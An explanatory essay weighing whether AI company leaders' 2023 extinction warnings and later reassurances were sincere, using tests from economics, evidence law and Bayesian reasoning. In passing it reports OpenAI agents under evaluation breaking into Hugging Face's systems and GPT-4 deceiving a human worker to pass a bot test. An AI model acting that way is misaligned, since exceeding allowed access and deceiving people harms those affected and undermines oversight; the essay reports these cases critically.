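# Judging AI companies' extinction warnings and their later reassurances by the same tests of sincerity

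## What did AI company leaders warn of in 2023, and how did their language change?

In May 2023 the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a public statement that treated human extinction as a possible result of the technology they were building. Some critics said the executives talked of extinction to make their products seem powerful and valuable (the hype charge), while others said they wanted rules that would favour their own companies (the capture charge). From late 2023 Altman in particular began to sound calmer, and other critics found this suspicious too.

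Here, a statement is sincere if the speaker believes it when making it, whether or not it is true or benefits them. It is strategic if the speaker makes it for its effect and would not have made it, or not in that form, without expecting to gain from it. "The 2023 warnings" are the public statements by AI company leaders that year that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "The later reassurance" means the calmer or more optimistic statements some of the same leaders made from late 2023 to 2025.

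### The 2023 warnings

Altman had begun giving warnings before May. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he described the bad outcome of advanced AI as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023). He was also promising wonders at the time. In the headline of Bove's article, he calls the A.I. future both "awesome" and "terrifying".

On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him his own 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman took up the suggestion and talked about employment. According to the rush transcript that Hendrix published as *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight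 of AI* (2023), he described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and ended by saying he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future.

Another witness, Gary Marcus, was an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of the industry. He told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Blumenthal turned back to Altman, who now said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* used the last phrase in its headline. This was a strong warning from a chief executive about his own field, but Altman did not use the word "extinction" in his answer.

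It does not occur in the document he submitted either. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) discussed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, and suggested that the government license or register the most capable models.

Altman was much blunter six days after the hearing. On 22 May he and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive." An existential risk is one that threatens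 humanity's survival or its whole future. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect and audit the largest projects. They called the problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".

They also gave two reasons for building the technology at all. They expected it to lead to a far better world, and they thought stopping everyone else would be risky and difficult, because it would take something like global surveillance and even that might fail.

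The extinction statement came out on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wrote it and collected the signatures. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed by that day, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

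The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* have very different stakes in the industry. Besides Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, those from companies include Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg and David Silver of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The best-known signatories outside the companies are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

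The same day, a Los Angeles Times headline (2023) raised the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Goudarzi asked why anyone would keep releasing and improving a technology they feared so much, and quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "the AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. The charges of hype and capture apply most directly to the company signatories, and don't explain very well why McKibben or Tribe signed.

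The signatories committed themselves to less than the headlines implied. The sentence they signed contains no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill anyone. Someone who put the chance of extinction at two percent could sign it sincerely, since a two percent chance of losing everyone is worth a global effort. She could also truthfully say that she expects things to turn out well. Some of the later cheerful statements therefore contradict the 2023 warnings much less than they first appear to.

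### The later reassurance

On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, Altman gave an interview to *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast. The newspaper published it as *I Think We're Heading Toward the Best World Ever* (2023), a headline taken from the interview. Altman also told the hosts that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, less than six months after the extinction statement. Taken literally, the two are consistent, since someone who thinks extinction unlikely but possible could say both. But his emphasis had plainly shifted from putting the danger first in May to dismissing it in November.

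In May 2024, in a public conversation with the president of MIT, Altman presented AI as potentially the biggest and best of the technological revolutions. He no longer counted himself among the doomsayers. But Brian Eastwood, who covered the event for MIT's business school, reported that Altman granted that his probability of doom "is not zero" and said he was happy that doomsayers existed, because they make people think harder.

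"The Intelligence Age", an essay Altman posted on his personal website on 23 September 2024, went further. He foresaw "massive prosperity", thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and wrote of deep learning, the method behind current AI, that "we will solve the remaining problems". His caveats included disruption in the labour market and, in a passage PC Gamer quoted, "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges". But Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he did not try to answer the fear, still held by many experts, that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers. The article also said OpenAI was reportedly about to close an investment round of around $6 billion, at a valuation of roughly $150 billion.

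Amodei published his own optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, a month later. It sketched what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty and government "if everything goes right". He rejected the label "doomer", but also wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, and that he and Anthropic would probably go on talking about risks more than benefits. One of his reasons for having said so little about the benefits until then was that AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". Anticipating that suspicion proves nothing about his sincerity, since a careful strategist would do the same, but it does mean that his essay cannot simply be treated, like Altman's, as a retreat from the 2023 warnings.

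Altman (2025) gave the fullest statement of the calm view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". (The singularity is an old name for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and progress becomes very hard to predict.) The nearest he came to giving a reason for the new tone was that the arrival of strong AI had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Yet the first step in his plan is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. In 2023 he and his co-founders had called the safety of superintelligence an open question. By his own account it was still open in 2025, but in the post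 he no longer mentioned extinction or what would happen if nobody answered the question.

Readers noticed the reassuring tone of Altman's post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine". *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) likened many of Altman's pronouncements to "hustles" or "pitches", and took the post's thesis to be that AI is all upside. That last reading is unfair, because the post puts alignment first on its list of things to do, but the complaint about tone is easy to understand.

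Altman never sounded uniformly calm. According to Fortune (2025), he agreed with nearly all of the comedian Theo Von's worries about AI and human purpose on Von's podcast in July 2025, but still offered a hopeful vision. Alarm did not return all at once in 2026, either. In July of that year, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Fortune (2026) described Altman as looking past superintelligence and thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about "what is the next thing". The public change in tone came in September, when Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI and Altman said he agreed.

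### Belief, truth and benefit

Arguments about these statements tend to run three separate questions together.

One test of sincerity is whether the speaker believed what they said. Marcus raised this question at the Senate hearing when he said that jobs were not what Altman feared most. He was accusing Altman of saying less than he believed, which can also be insincere. The answer can change over time, since a person can believe a warning in 2023, watch two years of AI systems behave tolerably well, and sincerely believe something milder in 2025.

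Whether a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity depends on how such machines behave and whether anyone learns to control them. When Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that making superintelligence safe was an unsolved research problem, they were describing the state of a technical field. A reader can check that claim against the research without forming any opinion of the three men.

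One test of a statement's sincerity is who benefits from it. Axios considered the funding round alongside "The Intelligence Age" and concluded that Altman had plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI would become. Who benefits is not always obvious, and a statement can also harm its speaker. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told people their product might replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them.

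Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone who sells smoke alarms profits from talk of house fires and is right that houses burn, but may or may not worry about fires.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligence stopped, has pressed this point hardest. Its reply to the charge of hype appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, under the heading *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. Even if executives are using danger to sell their products, that does not make the products harmless, because an executive's motives have no bearing on how a smart machine would act. Likewise, if talk of danger lost money, that would not make the danger real. Anyone who wants to know about the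 danger has to look at the technology. The institute adds that people with no company to promote were giving the same warning years before these companies existed, and that the companies themselves routinely play the danger down.

The institute is not neutral. It had a book to sell and a cause to advance, and a determined cynic could accuse it of hype too. By its own reasoning that would not matter, and the reasoning is sound on this point. However, its evidence about Altman needs a small correction. In a note, it contrasts his 2015 line with his 2023 appearance before Congress, where it says he did not mention the threat and listed privacy, disinformation and similar concerns. That matches his written testimony, but at the hearing, after Marcus pushed him, he did speak of significant harm to the world.

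Motive still matters in one way, as the institute concedes when it says profit can tell us "a little about how much to trust the CEOs". Many people cannot judge the technology themselves and rely on those who build it. For them the useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the speaker is sincere, divided by how probable it is if the statement is merely strategic. If Altman would have signed the extinction statement whether or not he believed it, the ratio is one, and his signature carries no information about his beliefs. Someone who thought extinction five percent likely before hearing of his signature should then still think it five percent likely. The signature gives her no reason to raise her estimate, or to drop it to zero, as people often do when they hear the warnings called hype.

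The same reasoning applies to the later reassurance, which creates a problem for critics on both sides. Axios attributed the optimism of 2024 to a funding round. But OpenAI also relied on investors' money in 2023. Altman mentioned in his testimony the multibillion-dollar investment that Microsoft had announced that January. A company in that position can gain from seeming powerful and also from seeming safe. So critics who doubt the later reassurance because it was convenient must ask whether the 2023 warnings were convenient too, and those who dismissed the warnings as salesmanship must ask the same about the reassurance. If convenience alone discredits a statement, it discredits both the warnings and the reassurance, and Altman's public words are no guide to what he believed in either period. If it doesn't, critics need a further test, and they must be willing to apply it to statements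 they agree with.

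## What tests are used to doubt the later reassurance?

Critics of the calmer statements seldom rely on convenience alone. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and capitalism in a newsletter called Obsolete, made an unusually full case in an essay of December 2024. He mainly wanted to answer people who thought Big Tech had cooked up the extinction story for its own ends. Along the way he gave several reasons to distrust executives who sounded relaxed, and his readers added a few more. Stripped of names and dates, the reasons that he and other doubters give amount to seven tests, which could apply to a statement by anyone with something to gain:

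1. Timing: did the message change when the speaker's incentive changed?
2. Cost: did the speaker pay anything for making the statement?
3. Private words: did the speaker say the same thing in private?
4. Conduct: did the speaker act like someone who believed it?
5. Earlier statements: did the speaker say the same before it paid to say it?
6. Peers: did other people with the same incentive say the same?
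7. Reasons: did the speaker give specific reasons?

Economists and lawyers have both worked on this problem. Economists ask what a listener can learn from someone who wants a particular reaction, and courts decide which statements a jury may hear.

### Cost

Lovely quoted several cheerful technology executives and said their optimism was "just what you'd expect from corporate executives". A company head who promises large benefits and manageable risks pleases his investors, his customers and most of his staff. He loses nothing by saying this and could say it just as easily if he were privately terrified.

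Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it, though he may well believe it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver, allowing for the sender's own interests, chooses an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides want similar things. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the message can convey everything the sender knows if both sides want exactly the same thing, but it gives the receiver no useful information if their interests are directly opposed.

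A numerical example shows how this applies to executives. Suppose the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. An executive knows the true figure and would like the public to act as though it were 0.1 lower. He cannot credibly report the exact number, because he would understate it, the public would correct for that, and he would then understate it further. But he can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The public then assumes the middle of the range he indicates, which is 0.85 if he sounds alarmed and 0.35 if he sounds calm.

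He has no reason to lie about which message is true. The public believes the figure is 0.85 if he gives the alarm and 0.35 if he reassures them. When the true figure is 0.8, he wants them to believe 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so he gives the alarm. When it is 0.65, he wants them to believe 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so he reassures them. If he wanted the public to be wrong by 0.25 or more, his messages would carry no information.

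Before the executive spoke, the public's estimate of the danger was 0.5. His reassurance lowers it to 0.35, whereas a warning would have raised it to 0.85. Because he profits from reassuring people, his reassurance is weak evidence, and a warning from him would be much stronger. For an executive who profits from fear, reassurance is the stronger evidence. A listener therefore has to know which statement benefits the speaker. People who call the warnings hype think companies profited from alarm in 2023, and people who doubt the reassurances think companies profited from calm afterwards. Both could be right if the incentive changed in between, but each group has to show that the incentive it describes existed.

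Acts can convey more than words. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973, using the example of schooling. Suppose good workers are worth 2 to an employer and poor workers 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Good workers need half as much effort as poor workers to complete the same schooling. Employers pay 2 to everyone who has reached a certain level of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. If the effort required is equivalent to 1.5 in pay for a poor worker, he won't bother. For a good worker it is equivalent to 0.75, so she will. Employers can then use schooling to identify the good workers, even if nobody learned anything at school.

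An act is a costly signal of a belief if someone who didn't hold the belief would lose too much by doing it. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself. The sacrifice must be greater, relative to what the act gains, for people who lack the belief than for people who hold it.

The head of an AI company could back a reassurance with a costly signal, such as a promise to pay, without limit, for any large disaster his systems caused. He would expect to pay little if he thought such disasters very unlikely, but would be risking ruin if he privately expected them. The promise would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim the money. Altman staked nothing comparable on his blog posts "The Intelligence Age" and "The Gentle Singularity."

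American courts use a version of the cost test. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must be so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or so likely to undermine a legal claim of theirs or expose them to liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement offered because it tends to incriminate the speaker must also be supported by circumstances that clearly show it is trustworthy.

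The Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), which FindLaw reproduces, that the exception rests on the common-sense idea that "even reasonable people who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. The Court read the rule narrowly. When someone confesses and blames a friend in the same statement, the exception covers only the confession, because mixing a lie with a damaging truth is a good way to lie.

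The same care helps when judging executives' statements. Altman's admission at MIT that his probability of doom was not zero went against his commercial interest, so it deserves some extra credit, but the praise of AI that came with it does not.

Courts differ over what counts as an interest. The federal rule covers money, property and legal exposure. New Jersey's rule adds "social interest", according to the New Jersey Courts. An executive who talks about extinction may look foolish to his peers without losing money, and that embarrassment would not count as harm to his interest under the federal rule.

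Under both versions of the rule, a statement that serves the speaker's own interest gets no special credit, but that doesn't make it false. Doubters of the reassurance often overlook this and conclude that the speaker was insincere because he gave up nothing by offering it. An honest optimist would have written a cheerful blog post too.

### Timing and earlier statements

Lovely's main complaint about Altman was that he changed his message when it suited him. Lovely wrote that Altman began to play down the idea of extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit and Altman closer to power. In a comment under the essay on Obsolete, Lovely wrote more generally that people "tone down the x-risk stuff as their companies get bigger" (x-risk is short for existential risk). Another reply suggested that a small company that needs talent and attention may gain from talking about extinction, while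 a big one comes under more ordinary corporate pressures. In the essay, Lovely listed investors, lawyers and regulators among those pressures, as well as superiors in the case of DeepMind, which Google had bought. He thought the fear of regulation might matter most.

The timing test can distinguish sincere reassurance from self-interested reassurance only when either the speaker's incentives or the evidence changed, but not both. A growing company gains experience along with money. Altman's incentives changed between 2015 and 2024, but so did his evidence, and the new evidence could have reassured an honest person too.

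Nobody can have learned very much about superintelligence in the six months between May and November 2023, which makes that shift look like a better case for the critic. But the critic also has to find an incentive that changed in those months, and OpenAI already wanted investors and customers in May.

The idea that leaders sound alarmed when their companies are small and calm when they are large can at least be tested, because it implies that alarm should not return as the companies keep growing. The call for slower development in September 2026, from Amodei and then Altman, therefore counts somewhat against it.

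A closely related test is whether the speaker said the same thing before they stood to profit from it. Lovely wrote that he would bet the AI founders' statements from a decade ago were close to what they really thought at the time. Altman made his "greatest threat" statement, which Blumenthal later read back to him in the Senate, in 2015. At a conference that year, according to Capital Brief, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. If those remarks reflected his real opinion, his later reassurance raises the question of what changed it.

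The legal counterpart is the rule on prior consistent statements. When a lawyer accuses a witness of making up her testimony, the other side may try to show that she told the same story earlier. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much earlier. Prosecutors had charged a father with sexually abusing his young daughter. His lawyers argued that the accusation was invented to keep the girl from having to leave her mother's home and return to him. In response, the prosecution called six witnesses, who described seven statements the girl had made about the abuse. But she had made them while staying with her mother, when the alleged motive already existed.

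The justices held, by five votes to four, that the rule did not allow these statements into evidence. An earlier statement can answer a charge that the speaker had a motive to lie only if it came before that motive. Repeating a statement seven times does little to answer the charge if the reason to lie was there all along. Lawyers call this the premotive requirement, and the equivalent here is a pre-motive statement, one made before the alleged reason to deceive existed.

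The appeals court in the same case had taken a looser view. Its judges weighed the strength of the girl's motive against the value of her statement as evidence, and let the jury's verdict stand. The Supreme Court objected that this left too much to each judge's discretion and that lawyers would not know before a trial which statements a judge would admit. Those are good reasons in a courtroom, but they don't apply to a newspaper reader who wants to know what Altman believes. The looser view is more useful to her because she can give some weight to a statement he made when his motive was weak, and more to one he made when he had none.

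Either way she has to work out when the motive arose. The justices in *Tome* admitted that this can be difficult, though they pointed out that judges had done it for over a century. Lawyers still dispute the timing. The Justice Department's brief in *Prieto v. United States*, which asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case, describes how defence counsel tried to exclude a witness's earlier statement by arguing that the witness already had a motive to fabricate when he made it.

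Altman published his "greatest threat" line in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. He made the conference remark that June, when he was already helping to set up the organisation. A critic could date the motive from the founding, from the first large outside investment or from the release of ChatGPT. She should choose the date before checking which of his statements came before or after it.

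The earlier statement must also match the later one. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit lists this among the four conditions it takes from *Tome*. The 2015 remarks match a warning of extinction fairly well, but they cannot support a prediction of massive prosperity because they do not match it.

But this doesn't show that Altman made up the talk of prosperity. The rule gives an accused speaker a way to answer a charge, but it doesn't let the accuser treat the lack of an earlier statement as proof of invention. Anyone who honestly changes her mind will also fail this test, because she used to say something else. So the absence of early statements of the same calm view hurts Altman only a little, though having made them would have helped him a good deal.

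### Private words and conduct

People's private statements seem closer to what they believe than their public ones. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker can convey more information to listeners who share more of his interests. That might explain the difference, since an executive usually shares more interests with his colleagues than with the public. But an executive trying to recruit a researcher worried about extinction has good reason to sound worried himself, even in private.

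Lovely compared what several technology leaders said in public with what they reportedly said in private. He cites Cade Metz's account in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Two years later, an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical".

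Zuckerberg was not among the people who gave the 2023 warnings, so this story is evidence about the industry's calm in general and is little evidence about Altman's. It would be damning if Zuckerberg had privately thought Musk was right, but he would have been just as anxious to keep lawmakers from believing Musk if he sincerely thought Musk was talking nonsense.

Critics often suspect Altman of fitting his words to his listeners. In a personal post, under a photograph of his husband and baby, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agrees with many of the lines in the post, but observes that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side" and notes that this was also a theme of a *New Yorker* profile. If he tells frightened people that their fear is justified and tells others that the change will be manageable, neither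 group learns much about what he believes. Still, a person can believe both things, and he said both in public. This test would count heavily against him only if critics had a private remark that contradicted the public ones.

Critics also compare what the companies say with what they do. Lovely pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that he regarded as the first real attempt to impose binding safety rules on AI in the United States. He concluded that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever it may have said. This opposition is awkward for an executive who asked for regulation in 2023, but much less so for one who now says that the danger is manageable. If he believed that, he would see less need for a strict law and would probably oppose the bill.

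A test of conduct is fair only if it is based on something a sincere optimist would be unlikely to do. For example, an executive who told the public not to worry while buying his family a place in a bunker would fail it badly.

### Peers and reasons

Lovely also collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". In November 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared the workings of AI to those of a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". By Lovely's count, Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

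He used this mainly to argue against the conspiracy theory, since more of these men should have taken up the scare story if it were profitable. But it is also a reason to doubt the reassurance. If nearly everyone who runs a giant technology company sounds calm, the job itself may lead people to sound that way, and Altman could have started to sound like the others without learning anything new about AI.

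The peers must have the same incentive, though, and a reader commenting on Obsolete gave a good reason to doubt that they do. He quoted a paper on the politics of open-source AI (AI that anyone may download and alter). GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts other people's code, had lobbied to exempt open-source AI from regulation, while OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft's money, had argued that the most powerful models should not be open. Each position suited the business of the company that took it. If two companies so close to Microsoft can take opposite positions, a chip maker and an AI laboratory may share even fewer incentives.

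A single quotation can also mislead, because a critic can make Nadella seem calm or worried by choosing which interview to quote. In February 2023, he said in an interview that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem". Four months later, he told *WIRED* that he was not worried.

Peers may also agree because they have seen the same facts. Ten engineers who all want the contract may call a bridge safe because it is safe.

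The last test is whether the speaker gave specific reasons. Lovely accepted that AI leaders might have changed their minds honestly as they watched the technology develop. But he did not think the obvious reason, that ChatGPT mostly does what its users and developers intend, was good enough. He thought it would be a grave mistake to conclude from this that anyone can reliably control a superintelligence.

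Altman has sometimes given reasons for his reassurances. In a discussion of his essay, Lovely quoted a Fox News interview in which Altman was asked what would happen if AI became smarter than people or decided to take over. Altman replied that the internet and society as a whole are already smarter than any one person, and that people know how to deal with such things as long as no person or company has vastly more power than everyone else. Lovely took this as a sign that Altman was dropping his old fears now that it was convenient.

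Altman's answer was at least specific enough to argue with. Society consists of people, who mostly want to go on living, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about that. His answer also fails to explain why he changed his view, since the internet and society were already smarter than any one person in 2015, when he was alarmed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the arrival of strong AI had turned out less weird than expected. That better explains the change because it refers to something that happened between his alarm and his reassurance.

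Reasons matter because listeners can check them. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik distinguishes cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, in which he can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Real speech usually falls between these extremes. "I feel better about this than I used to" is close to cheap talk. "We ran these tests, and here are the results" is closer to disclosure, because an outsider who repeats the tests may catch a lie.

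When a speaker could easily show good evidence and doesn't, listeners can reasonably wonder whether he has any. This test is limited because companies keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, many honest people are bad at explaining why they changed their minds, and a careful liar would have his reasons ready.

### Adding up the results

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. One reader of Lovely's essay thought that Altman's actions were "entirely consistent with" those of a man who had hyped the risk of extinction to win funding and then played it down once that was more profitable. That may be true, but his actions might be just as consistent with those of a man who was frightened and later became less so.

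Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let S mean that the speaker believed the statement and M that it was merely strategic, made for its effect by someone who did not believe it. E is the new evidence. In the form that uses odds, the rule is:

P(S given E) / P(M given E) = [P(S) / P(M)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given M)]

P stands for probability. The left side shows the odds that the speaker was sincere after considering the evidence. These equal the odds before considering the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the last fraction in the formula.

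Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent, that Altman believed his calmer statements. She then learns something that is twice as likely if they were merely strategic. The likelihood ratio is one half, which cuts the odds to 3 to 2, or 60 percent, so she should be less sure of his sincerity but still think it more likely than not. Nobody has measured these ratios for statements by AI executives, and two careful people could choose different ones. But to write down a ratio, each would have to say how likely the evidence would be if the speaker were honest.

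An executive who believed his statement and published it the week before a funding round belongs under S. The timing and cost tests can show that he was being tactical, but they show much less about whether he believed what he said.

Several tests can also rest on one fact. Suppose the same reader notices that Altman grew calmer as OpenAI grew, that he gave up nothing by being calm, that he had not expressed this calm before it benefited him, and that other rich executives were calm too. If she gives each observation a likelihood ratio of one half and multiplies all four, the odds that he was sincere drop from 3:1 to 3:16, or from 75 percent to about 16 percent.

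But all four observations may come from the same fact, that the head of a big company benefits from sounding calm. Once she has allowed for that fact, the other three are nearly as likely if Altman is honest as if he is dishonest. Their ratios are then close to one, and the odds should stay near 3 to 2. The general rule is to multiply the ratio for the first piece of evidence by the ratio for the second *given the first*, and so on. The second piece still counts for anything new it contains, such as a peer with the same incentive who disagreed.

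The timing test and the test of earlier statements overlap most, because both use the same chronology. The cost and conduct tests overlap whenever the conduct is costly. If a company delays a profitable product because its head thinks it unsafe, the delay passes both tests but is only one piece of evidence for his sincerity. An old e-mail could pass three tests by being private, early and full of reasons, and it would also count as only one piece of evidence.

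## Were the warnings a way to make the companies look valuable?

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, but the heads of the leading AI companies warned that their technology might kill everyone. Critics call this hype. They argue that anything able to wipe out humanity must be extremely powerful, so a warning about AI is also a boast about it. On this view, the speaker loses nothing by giving the warning and may attract investors, recruits and reporters.

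### How fear could sell a product

Brian Merchant made this argument at length in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), two months before the extinction statement. He wrote that OpenAI was selling fearsome power, so it didn't need to worry about scaring customers away. Ordinary people would try ChatGPT out of curiosity, but Merchant expected most of OpenAI's income to come from companies, whose managers often buy automation because they fear their competitors will. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that this fear drove much of the automation of factories in the 1970s and 1980s. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had just estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs.

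This explains warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. A manager who hears that a rival could do the same work with half the staff has a reason to buy the software. A warning that a future version might kill her gives her a reason to buy only if she concludes that today's version must be impressive too. Most of Merchant's examples were milder than extinction. Altman had said he was "a little bit scared", and Sutskever had said that it would one day be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models.

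After the executives signed the extinction statement, other critics applied the argument to extinction warnings. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, a column for *The Independent*, called the statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign". He observed that most technology companies promise to change your life, while these companies claimed they could end it. He also thought the comparison with pandemics made AI seem like a natural hazard, when the signatories were choosing to build it. Yet he called the danger "very real indeed".

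Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, was harsher, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The same article quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the people giving the warnings to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend to have. But the fuller quotation in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* shows that Rushkoff was talking about the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign that letter, and many of the people who did had no such model to pause. Rushkoff was also gentler when Popular Science asked him for a comment as short as the extinction statement, writing, "They mean well. Most of them."

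Michael Timothy Bennett, who researches artificial general intelligence, wrote in The Conversation that there were commercial incentives to manufacture fear, though he mainly meant licences that would keep out competitors. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* summed up the charge as "The paranoia is the marketing."

The likeliest reason an executive would choose a warning over an ordinary boast is that people discount boasts. He sounds like a salesman when he says his product will transform the economy, but if he says it frightens him, he seems to be admitting something against his own interest. Listeners give such admissions extra credit, as courts do, and may then also believe the implied claim that the product is powerful. But this works only on people who don't suspect it, and professional investors ought to be among the hardest to fool because they hear sales pitches for a living.

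Critics were still making the charge in 2026, when Anthropic's warnings about its model Claude Mythos renewed the dispute. Bender told the BBC that such warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), an item from her own university. As in 2023, she thought they distracted people from the harm that AI companies were already doing. A few months earlier, she had been just as scornful of the term "AI", which she translates as "venture capitalists, please give us money" in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). If the term alone can attract investment, companies have little need for extinction warnings to raise money.

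Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who used to work on AI ethics at Google, told The Herald in 2024 that those who control AI have an interest in persuading everyone else that nobody can control it, because people who feel helpless don't make demands. She applied this to promises of paradise as well as predictions of doom, and added that some of the enthusiasts really believe what they say.

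The most concrete complaint concerns system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a model's training, failures and risks. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) discusses a story from the GPT-4 system card that the historian Yuval Noah Harari likes to repeat. In the story, the model tricks a human worker into solving a test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI didn't mention the prompts and other help people had given the model. The article suggests that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it was because that is the best advertising there is. The omission is better evidence of hype than any general argument about incentives, because a careful safety report would have mentioned the help. But OpenAI could have left it out through carelessness, and the story is about deceiving one worker, not about human extinction.

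### The GPT-2 episode

OpenAI had faced the same accusation four years before the extinction statement. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue a few lines of text for a page or more in fluent prose. But getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

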